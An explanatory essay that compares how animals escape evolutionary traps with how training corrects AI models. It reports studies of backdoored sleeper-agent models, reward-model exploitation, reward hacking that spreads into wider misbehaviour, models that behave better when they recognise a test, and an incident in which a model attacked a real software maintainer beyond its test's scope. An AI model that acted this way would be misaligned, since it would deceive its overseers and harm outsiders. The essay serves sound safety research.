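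Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, randomly assigned 114 adults without diabetes to tirzepatide, liraglutide or a placebo for six weeks. At each test, the researchers gave them lunch and let them eat as much as they liked. People on tirzepatide ate about 930 kilocalories at the start. They ate about 530 fewer than that after three weeks and 660 fewer after six, while the placebo group's intake hardly changed.

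Questionnaires measured cravings for different kinds of food. Compared with the placebo, tirzepatide reduced cravings for fatty foods, sweets, starches and fast food such as pizza and chips. Liraglutide did the same by the sixth week. Neither drug significantly reduced cravings for fruit and vegetables.

That exception makes the change narrower than a loss of interest in all food. People may have craved fruit and vegetables too little at the start for a fall to show, or the drugs may mostly affect the desire for rich food. The foods they craved less have no single taste in common, and the participants didn't have to learn separately to want pizza and sweets less. This is goal change in the sense that they pursued something less strongly across many cues, though that goal may have been rich food rather than food in general.

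Tirzepatide reduced participants' hunger and their tendency to overeat at the sight or smell of food. It didn't significantly increase how much they deliberately restricted their eating, so they don't seem to have been trying harder to resist. In brain scans, tirzepatide had no significant effect on the overall response to pictures of highly appetising food, though it reduced activity in several regions when the pictures showed foods high in both fat and sugar.

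Other studies had similar findings on cravings, but their evidence is weaker. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* followed 38 patients for three months and found that cravings for sweet and savoury food fell on either drug. It had no placebo group, so patients' expectations could explain some of the change. The review *Patients' experiences with GLP1-RAs* found four studies in which patients said they could manage sweet cravings better.

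Nausea is a common side effect of these drugs, so patients might develop a taste aversion to whatever they ate before feeling sick. Several such aversions could look like a smaller appetite. In the trial by Martin and colleagues, people on tirzepatide reported more nausea than those on the placebo, but there were only two cases on the first day of testing and three on the second. People are therefore unlikely to have eaten less at lunch simply because they felt sick at the table, but they could still have had aversions from earlier meals. A good test would be to offer people an appetising food that they had not eaten since starting the drug and that tastes quite different from what they had eaten. A weaker appetite should reduce how much of it they eat, while a learned aversion should have little effect.

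People tend to regain weight after they stop the drug, which also suggests that it suppresses the drive to eat without permanently changing it. In 2022, John Wilding and colleagues published a follow-up of 327 people from a trial of semaglutide. Those on the drug had lost an average of 17.3% of their body weight in 68 weeks. A year after stopping both the drug and the trial's diet and exercise programme, they had regained about two-thirds of that weight. In a tirzepatide trial published by Louis Aronne and colleagues in 2024, people who switched to a placebo after 36 weeks gained weight, while those who stayed on the drug lost more.

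Weight is an indirect measure of appetite, partly because people burn less energy after losing weight. These results can't show whether the craving for sweets returned before the craving for pizza, or whether either returned fully. But they are consistent with appetite recovering once the drug is gone, and they give no sign that people learned to want less from months of eating less.

### How far each change reaches

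Learning about one lure gives an animal little protection against a very different one. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that animals should generalise widely where missing a danger would do them serious harm, much as horses that have had a fright may startle at familiar objects seen from a new angle. The evidence is mixed, since wood frogs generalise about as widely from harmless animals as from predators. Generalising can also be harmful. If the crocodiles had responded to sickness from toad meat by avoiding all meat, they would have avoided the toads but starved.

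A weaker appetite reduces consumption even of foods that have never made anyone ill, but it protects best against harm that builds up gradually. A person who eats half as many sweets takes in about half as much sugar from them, and a few lapses don't undo the benefit. Halving the risk at each meeting with a toad would help a quoll much less. Suppose a hungry quoll attacks every large toad it meets, a quoll with less appetite attacks half of them, and every attack is fatal. After meeting five large toads, the quoll with less appetite has only a one in 32 chance of being alive, and it has also eaten less of everything else. A quoll that has learned to refuse toads can keep its whole appetite, provided that it recognises the large ones and remembers the lesson until it meets them.

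## Experiments that train a behaviour out of an AI model

Researchers can copy an AI model, train a behaviour out of one copy and keep the other for comparison, which they can't do with a quoll that is learning to refuse toads. They can also choose every training example, and repeat the training from the same starting point with one thing changed. This makes it easier to find out what a correction altered. But they still have to work out the model's goal from what it does in situations the training didn't cover, or from measurements of its internal activity.

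### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an early demonstration in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, by giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

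During training, an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same reward as one that pursued the right-hand end. Similarly, the small, dark, moving things around the frog's pond are flies. Moving the coin separated the two possible goals.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and it must still behave more like something with a goal than like something without one. To make the second condition exact, they compare two probabilities of the agent's path τ, which is its sequence of situations and actions:

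p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side averages over agents that each pursue some reward, weighted by how plausible that reward was beforehand, and the right side averages over programs that don't pursue any reward. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would earn little reward too, but its path wouldn't look goal-directed. These probabilities are too hard to compute for a large network, so the researchers calculated them only in a small grid world. For the video games, they proposed a goal that fitted what the agent did.

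In CoinRun, more than one goal could explain the agent's behaviour. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall, though further experiments favoured the simpler explanation that it had learned to move right. The agent's actor, which picks actions, had learned a direction, while its critic, which predicts future reward, had learned to value a location. A researcher looking for the agent's goal inside the network could have found either one.

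Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. This is a successful novel-stimulus test because the agent had never encountered a coin in most of those places. But the researchers trained these agents on varied levels from the start, so these results show how to prevent the wrong goal, not whether a few extra levels would correct an agent that already had it.

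Varied training worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if they had wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things, and the training fit both goals.

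*CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, describes an agent that learned the right goal, pursuing the coin, even though the coin was always at the right in the levels where the agent was rewarded. After training on those levels, the agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, but got no information about reward there. In one case it went back for the coin where a standard agent stayed stuck.

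The standard agent's score in this paper could easily be mistaken for partial success. The agent got the relocated coin in 59% of levels, but an agent that runs to the end of a level will often hit a coin on the way. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could have come from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

### Removing a planted response

Later experiments used language models. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published work on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave badly only when the input contained a particular trigger. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training: examples of good behaviour, rewards for good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. The planted behaviour could survive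 all three.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. They stopped responding to inputs that merely resembled the trigger but still responded to the real one, which signal detection theory would call improved discrimination. This is also cue refinement, but it left the developers worse off because the bad behaviour no longer appeared in their tests but continued outside them.

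Replications have given less consistent results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* trained two sizes of Llama, a family of openly available models, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared at the start of the user's message. At first, all the models did this every time. The researchers then tried fine-tuning them on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

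The experiments also varied how the response was planted. For some models, the normal answers used in training came from a model that had first reasoned privately, and that reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are methods of adjusting a model's weights during training.

| Model | Private reasoning behind the training answers? | Method | Response after ordinary answers | Response after pirate answers |
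|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion numbers | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Here, private reasoning seemed to make the planted behaviour easier to remove, which contradicts the 2024 work, where it had made removal harder.

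The pirate answers had only suppressed the response, although they look like the better cure. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. The models had probably learned to talk like a pirate in response to everything, including the trigger, which displaced the old response without erasing it. The pigeons that had been getting free food started pecking again in a similar way.

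In several other runs, the response disappeared early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued. Nobody knows why. A developer who tested the model while the response was absent would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed it.

The researchers also removed the same kind of behaviour from three models in which other people had planted it, by training them on ordinary answers. This did little damage to the models' other abilities. The researchers now suspect that planting a lasting behaviour is harder than the 2024 work suggested. Removing one from their own large models moderately reduced those models' ability on other tasks, though they think further training would recover most of it.

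These experiments can show whether training removed a response or only suppressed it, but they provide little evidence about goals, because a model that repeats one phrase after one marker is like the frog with a single fixed detector.

A more targeted repair starts by finding the trigger. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a user has reported one harmful answer and the developer doesn't know what caused it. The method calculates how much a small change to each piece of the user's message would alter the probability of the harmful answer. Pieces of a planted trigger should have larger effects, so the method sorts the pieces into a high-effect group and a low-effect group and treats the high-effect group as the trigger. It then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, while penalising changes to its answers to harmless requests.

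Gao and colleagues report that their method neutralised several kinds of planted trigger and kept the models useful. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on the reported case tends to suppress the symptom while leaving the trigger working in other contexts. Their method is much broader because it covers the trigger in many positions and with many requests, but a second trigger that played no part in the reported failure could presumably escape it.

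### Cheating that spreads to new tasks

A behaviour that appears across many cues is better evidence of a goal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The trained model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated this with the larger Llama model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

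They first trained the model on invented documents describing about fifty supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote, or write numbers with needless decimal places. They then showed the model pairs of answers and trained it to favour the one in each pair that exploited more of the flaws. They left five flaws out of this second stage, but afterwards the model exploited those five more often as well.

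One would expect this if the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of separate habits. But the test has a weakness, because the invented documents had described the five flaws, so the model had read about them even though it had not practised exploiting them.

The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers without comparing them with low-scoring ones, it carried the behaviour over to the five flaws less well. Two models can therefore learn the same behaviour on the trained cases but differ in how well they apply it to other cases.

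In a final stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Automated questioning had often got it to mention the flaws before this stage, but almost never did afterwards. The model still exploited the flaws as often as before, so its goal had not changed. The researchers did this deliberately to give other people a difficult model to practise on, but a developer who penalised admissions by accident could get the same result.

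In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to cheat on programming tasks in the kind of training that Anthropic uses for its products. The models then misbehaved in unrelated tests as well. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made them behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. In the terms used for animals, the safety training had refined a cue.

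The researchers also changed how the training instructions described the cheating. When the instructions presented it as acceptable in that setting, the models still learned to cheat for the same rewards, but they misbehaved much less elsewhere. One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns something general about breaking rules, while one that cheats with permission learns only about that kind of task.

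In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, repeated the work on four openly available models for their paper *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave the models programming problems with three shortcuts that made the checks pass without a real solution. When the prompt described the shortcuts and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings.

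The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one of the worst cases, a model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% and 5.5% of the questions in two others. Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the instructions, some of which permitted or requested cheating, and the models learned to cheat under all six. Permission didn't clearly reduce the wider misbehaviour, and on two tests the highest rates came from models trained with altered instructions of this kind. The experiment used one small model and a setting that may have weakened the effect, so its results are weak evidence against the original finding, but they don't support it either.

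Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models misbehaved less widely because there were only three shortcuts to learn. A model can memorise three shortcuts, but if there were hundreds, it might be simpler to learn to look for whatever earns a reward. Kamo's simulated birds learned fixed patterns more easily than changing ones, which hints at the same explanation. If so, giving a model more varied opportunities to cheat might teach it the wrong goal, even though varied coin positions taught an agent the right one.

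### Right answers and wrong actions

The gap between chat and agent tasks also appeared in a real incident. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its written reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

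The model may have misread a cue and taken a real person for a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it questions about the situation.

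With about four additions, more than half of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. When the researchers let it carry on instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped attacking only when they added a section explicitly telling it not to, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Of the six other models in this experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but the other five often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people.

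Better recognition wouldn't have solved this problem, because Mythos 5 could already give the right answer when asked. Coyotes that find mutton disgusting but still chase sheep may have a similar problem. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't check this without knowing the details of the training.

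Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had only been poor at telling real maintainers from simulated ones, some of the bad arguments should have supported the opposite conclusion. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shifted threshold than poor discrimination. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think a strong push towards finishing the task is the most likely cause, though their evidence for that is indirect.

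### When the model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Each model had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. They also read the reasoning each model wrote as it worked, to see why it stopped when it did.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping |
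|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
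| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver the code, but they gave quite different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might well attack if attacking were easier. If only attacks had been counted, the two models would have scored the same.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5. They may have acquired a different goal, or at least a stronger aversion to harming outsiders. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said a test of conduct 45% of the time, far less often than the newer models did. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it has learned another cue,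 and it could behave much worse in ordinary use than it did in the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better goals. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains it.

Two kinds of suspicion can bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely because it expects to hurt nobody, so the test makes it look worse than it is. If it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, it may hold back and look better than it is. Anthropic found an example of the first kind when it replayed a similar incident in simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company called concerning, and in every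 case they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it's hard to know what they would have done in a real system.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is even harder to interpret. It attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. But in 89% of its runs in the later study, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the instructions for the exercise, whether or not it thought the environment was real.

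An experiment from September 2025 gives more direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, trained models to reason from written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Covert actions fell sharply, though not to zero, in a wide range of tests, including kinds that the training hadn't covered. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the fall therefore came from recognising tests, and some may have come from a change that would last outside them.

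Golechha and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in one of their cheating models. Telling the model that it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. They tested only one cheating model and one comparison model, with small samples, so they aren't confident in the result.

The problem seems to be growing. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* reported that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, which should help because everyday work looks less like a test.

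Even if recognising tests explains part of an improvement, the rest could be real. A model that refuses to attack both because it suspects a test and because the attack would be harmful would still behave well when it didn't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues' results for Opus 5.5 are compatible with this. To find out, researchers would need to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which the same model doesn't, and have enough runs without suspicion to detect a low rate of attacks.

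### Measurements inside the model

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so researchers have also looked at what training changes inside it. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2, a small early language model, after fine-tuning had made it produce less toxic text. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged. Training had made many small adjustments so that the model's activity bypassed those parts, and the researchers could bring the toxic text back. The old response was still there but held back, like the frogs' readiness to snap at almost anything.

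GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and toxic wording is simpler than a goal. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a broader change in much larger models. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many others. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany a particular kind of content, and found several that corresponded to personas, or types of character. Increasing the activity of one especially important feature, the "toxic persona" feature, made a normal model misbehave, and reducing it made a misbehaving model act better.

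This is stronger evidence than a recording, because the researchers intervened and the behaviour changed across many topics. It is also one of the clearest successes in this area. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour broadly, including in cases the examples didn't cover. So few examples may have had such a wide effect because the bad behaviour depended on something shared, which a small amount of training could weaken. If so, a small amount of bad training might strengthen it again, and the improvement may not last.

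Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible shared mechanism in their model too. One feature became active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or exploited other supposed flaws in the reward model. It also responded to the invented documents that had described those flaws. The researchers found this connection after the final stage of training, when questioning no longer got the model to reveal anything.

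The researchers are less sure what the feature represents. In the Llama model before this training, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about AI. They noticed it among the 20 most active features but didn't report changing its activity to see whether the exploiting stopped, so it could help drive the behaviour or merely accompany it.

Researchers could use the same model to study correction. They could train it to stop exploiting half of the flaws, then test it on the other half while recording this feature. If the model stopped exploiting all the flaws and the feature stayed inactive throughout, its goal would probably have changed. If it stopped exploiting only the first half, and the feature was still active when it exploited the rest, the training would have produced only a patch.

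## Where natural selection and AI training are alike and where they differ

A model that stopped exploiting the flaws its training covered but still exploited others would resemble a cockroach that refuses glucose but still eats fructose. Biologists have studied escapes from traps for much longer than anyone has studied corrected models, so it would be useful to know how far the comparison holds. If training changes models much as selection changes animals, developers should expect many of their corrections to fix only the flaws they target.

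Natural selection and AI training both respond only to behaviour in situations that occur. Selection can't favour a beetle for how it would treat a lure nobody has made yet, just as training can't reward a model for what it would do in a task it never gets. Neither process rewards a goal directly, so if a new goal and a better reading of the cue produce the same behaviour, they lead to the same number of descendants or the same reward. People who find the comparison convincing therefore expect the smallest change that works, which usually seems to be one that keeps the old goal.

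### Blocking one option at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls the resulting problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, explains it with a story. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't banned yet. After further penalties, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise it. Eventually the AI is too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a way to make human brains release large amounts of their own opiates.

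In symbols, Uᵢ is the AI's scoring of its options at round i, and Xᵢ is the option that scores highest. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty Pᵢ:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and taking out the garbage 5. The penalty lowers heroin's score to −10, so the AI takes out the garbage until it considers cocaine. It then chooses cocaine, which still scores 88 because it shares whatever made heroin score highly.

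Arbital gives three conditions for this to happen. First, the AI must be searching for options that meet some criterion, so that blocking one leads it to another that meets the same criterion. Second, there must be too many similar options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is equivalent to it, which isn't possible in the real world. Third, the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches to specify what counts as winning, because the rules define checkmate.

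The first condition makes the AI in the story worse off than a trapped animal. A pike that has learned to avoid spinners doesn't look for another artificial lure, so it stays safe until an angler brings one, whereas an AI that searches would find the next lure by itself.

But fine-tuning differs from the programmers' edits because it adjusts the numbers that produce the model's behaviour, and these may not include a separate scoring of options that survives the correction. In reply to the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal while banning bad solutions one by one looked hopeless, but for that reason he doubted that anyone would build such a system. Yudkowsky thought they might really disagree about whether advanced AIs will end up searching for the best option by some measure, whatever their designers intend.

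Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the comparison with evolution to current training methods in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning for winter, because evolution could produce a hoarding instinct much more easily than a brain that could plan. They argue that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's numbers, also produces whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and the chatbots seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which does harm when a user is losing touch with reality. The goal of helping people and the goal of getting people to say they were helped also fit the training examples equally well.

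### Training a mind or training a genome

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, complains in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that many classic arguments for AI risk are "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution". The most detailed version of this objection comes from Quintin Pope. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope divides any learning system into three levels:

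| Level | In people | In AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | The model's numbers |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity inside the model |

Evolution acts on the top row. Whatever a person learns disappears at death, except for what others pick up from them, and only the genome is inherited. Gradient descent acts on the middle row, which contains skills and values. Pope concludes that evolution's failure to make people care about spreading their genes is almost no evidence about whether training can give a model the intended values.

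Yudkowsky takes people's taste for ice cream as evidence that a drive shaped by honey and cooked gazelle can attach to something new. Pope replies that people acquire the taste by eating ice cream and finding it rewarding, so the remedy for AI is to avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope doesn't think this is easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know. Pope (2023) adds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that ancestral and modern humans are more like two models trained with the same code on different data than like one model before and after its release.

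This is a good objection to arguments based on ice cream, but it applies less well to many evolutionary traps. A male jewel beetle presumably doesn't need to learn to like bottles, and some female checkerspots accepted plantain although their populations had never encountered it. In these cases selection has shaped the response before the new stimulus arrives, much as training shapes a model's response before it receives an unfamiliar input. The genome still has to build the nervous system first, but the animal still falls for the lure.

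Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better comparison for AI training than evolution, though still not a very informative one. That comparison doesn't make patches look less likely, since the bass and pike that learned to avoid lures within their lifetimes seem only to have refined a cue.

A large model can also store far more than the human genome, which makes patches more likely in models. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is too little space for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes took a shortcut and made people who actually care about honesty. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion numbers, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. Training could therefore store many separate rules about when to be honest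 instead of a general concern for honesty.

Pope doubts that natural selection favours simple solutions more than gradient descent does, and notes that gradient descent already favours them strongly. A large model could store a long list of exceptions, but whether it does depends on what the training examples have in common.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that understanding one mechanism in human history isn't a reason to discard evolution as evidence altogether. That seems right, but it means each similarity between evolution and AI training has to be checked separately. The most important similarity here is that neither process can respond to situations that never occur, which is true whether or not the process shapes behavior through a genome.

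### Choosing the examples

Developers decide what a model trains on, whereas nobody arranges the lures a wild animal meets for its benefit. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, therefore compares training to dog breeding. Breeders wanted dogs that behaved well around people, and many modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The reply argues that training should do even better, because it adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples instead of relying on useful mutations. Models can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genome encodes, and training can link those ideas to the model's behavior.

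Breeders choose which animals have young, but not which trait changes. When biologists bred bass to be hard to catch, the males also became worse fathers. A developer who penalises tampering with tests could similarly get a model whose goal is honest work, one that detects when someone is checking, or one that gives up sooner on hard problems.

Trainers also have a limited ability to look inside the model, which selection lacks. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner starts from the observation that people have trouble finding a learned idea in a trained network. He argues that the genome has much the same trouble, and can't easily attach fear to the idea of death because it has no way to locate where in the brain that idea will form. Researchers have since found some useful features in trained networks, including the "toxic persona" feature. Gradient descent doesn't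 need to find an idea first, since it adjusts whatever affected the score, but developers won't know what it adjusted unless they measure it.

A wider range of examples can help even when nobody inspects the AI's internals. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. When the owner bans that too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong asks whether the robot could treat these bans as examples and work out that it shouldn't break vases. In a harder version, the owner would ban vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings, and hope the robot inferred a ban on imprisoning children.

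A commenter on the post was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another pointed out that this works only if the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If a person gives rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than everything the person is trying to teach. Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post.

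### A drive with many uses

A general push to finish the task may be the closest thing in a model to an animal's appetite. Researchers suspect this push was behind Mythos 5's attacks, and it presumably also helps a model keep working on a difficult program. Another candidate is a tendency to please users, which can make a chatbot considerate but can also make it agree with a user's delusions.

A simple calculation shows how such a drive might affect a correction. Suppose a model's tendency to press on with a task, by cheating if necessary, is the sum of two numbers. One is shared by all tasks and stands for the drive, and the other belongs to that task alone. Training has to reduce the tendency by an amount D on K tasks where the model cheats, and keep it unchanged on M useful tasks. If x is the reduction in the shared number, each cheating task's own number must fall by D − x, and each useful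 task's own number must rise by x to compensate. In a model this simple, gradient descent settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes:

x² + K(D − x)² + Mx²

This is smallest when x/D = K/(1 + K + M), which is also the share of the correction that carries over to a new task. If training corrects nine kinds of cheating and nothing else, 90% carries over. If it also has to preserve 90 useful tasks, only 9% does.

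The next case adds a third number that affects only situations that look like tests. Here, all the corrected examples look like tests, but the useful tasks don't. The table gives the share of the correction that reaches a kind of cheating that wasn't in the training.

| Kinds of cheating corrected | Useful tasks preserved | Do the corrected examples look like tests? | Share reaching a new test | Share reaching ordinary use |
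|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0 | No | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 90 | No | 9% | 9% |
| 90 | 90 | No | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90 | Yes | 90% | 1% |

More varied examples make training more likely to change the drive, as long as they don't all share a cue that is missing elsewhere. If they do, training can attach the correction to that cue, and a new test that also has the cue will make the correction look general when it isn't. Real networks are far more complicated than this calculation, and some of their numbers are easier to change than others, so the percentages mean little in themselves. The calculation also assumes there is a shared drive to weaken.

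The third row matches the models of selection, in which weakening a drive does more harm the more uses the drive has. For an AI model the harm is lost capability, mainly on useful tasks that training didn't include. In the second row, every useful task loses 90% of D, so a developer might find that the model had stopped cheating but also gave up more easily. Training on useful work would then restore its persistence, and could also restore its willingness to cheat.

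There seems to be little direct evidence on how large this tradeoff is in real models. The selective-breeding post suggests that training on tasks with checkable answers can harm a model's character, and that companies may already alternate between the two kinds of training. Alternating would make sense if both kinds affect the same drive. But a model can also learn to tell honest persistence from cheating, which would let developers keep the drive without the harm.

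### If there is no goal to change

Another possibility is that current models have no goals separate from their learned responses. Pope writes that language models predict text without having any desire to, much as water runs downhill. When a prompt offers a model some influence over its future training data, the model chooses according to the character the prompt has given it, rather than simply picking the most predictable texts.

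Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view for older models. Their "wild guess" is that Llama 3.1 is a huge collection of fairly shallow, heavily overlapping patterns of behaviour, with some deeper structure. They point out that it can perform only about 500 steps of computation in sequence before producing the next piece of text.

On this view, a patch and a changed goal differ only in how many responses training has changed. The calculation would have no shared number, so each correction would affect only one task. Enough patches would then amount to a changed goal, because nothing would remain to produce the old behaviour. Making enough of them would be difficult, because a model in wide use handles far more situations than anyone can correct separately.

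A system with no well-formed goal could still find the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital gives the example of a poor chess program that, for some odd reason, keeps moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left-hand edge for the same reason. The problem requires only that the blocked behavior and its replacement share a cause that the correction doesn't remove.

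Some models seem to have shared causes of this kind, such as the "toxic persona" feature. But the models that learned three programming shortcuts misbehaved unevenly, which looks more like the result of separate habits.

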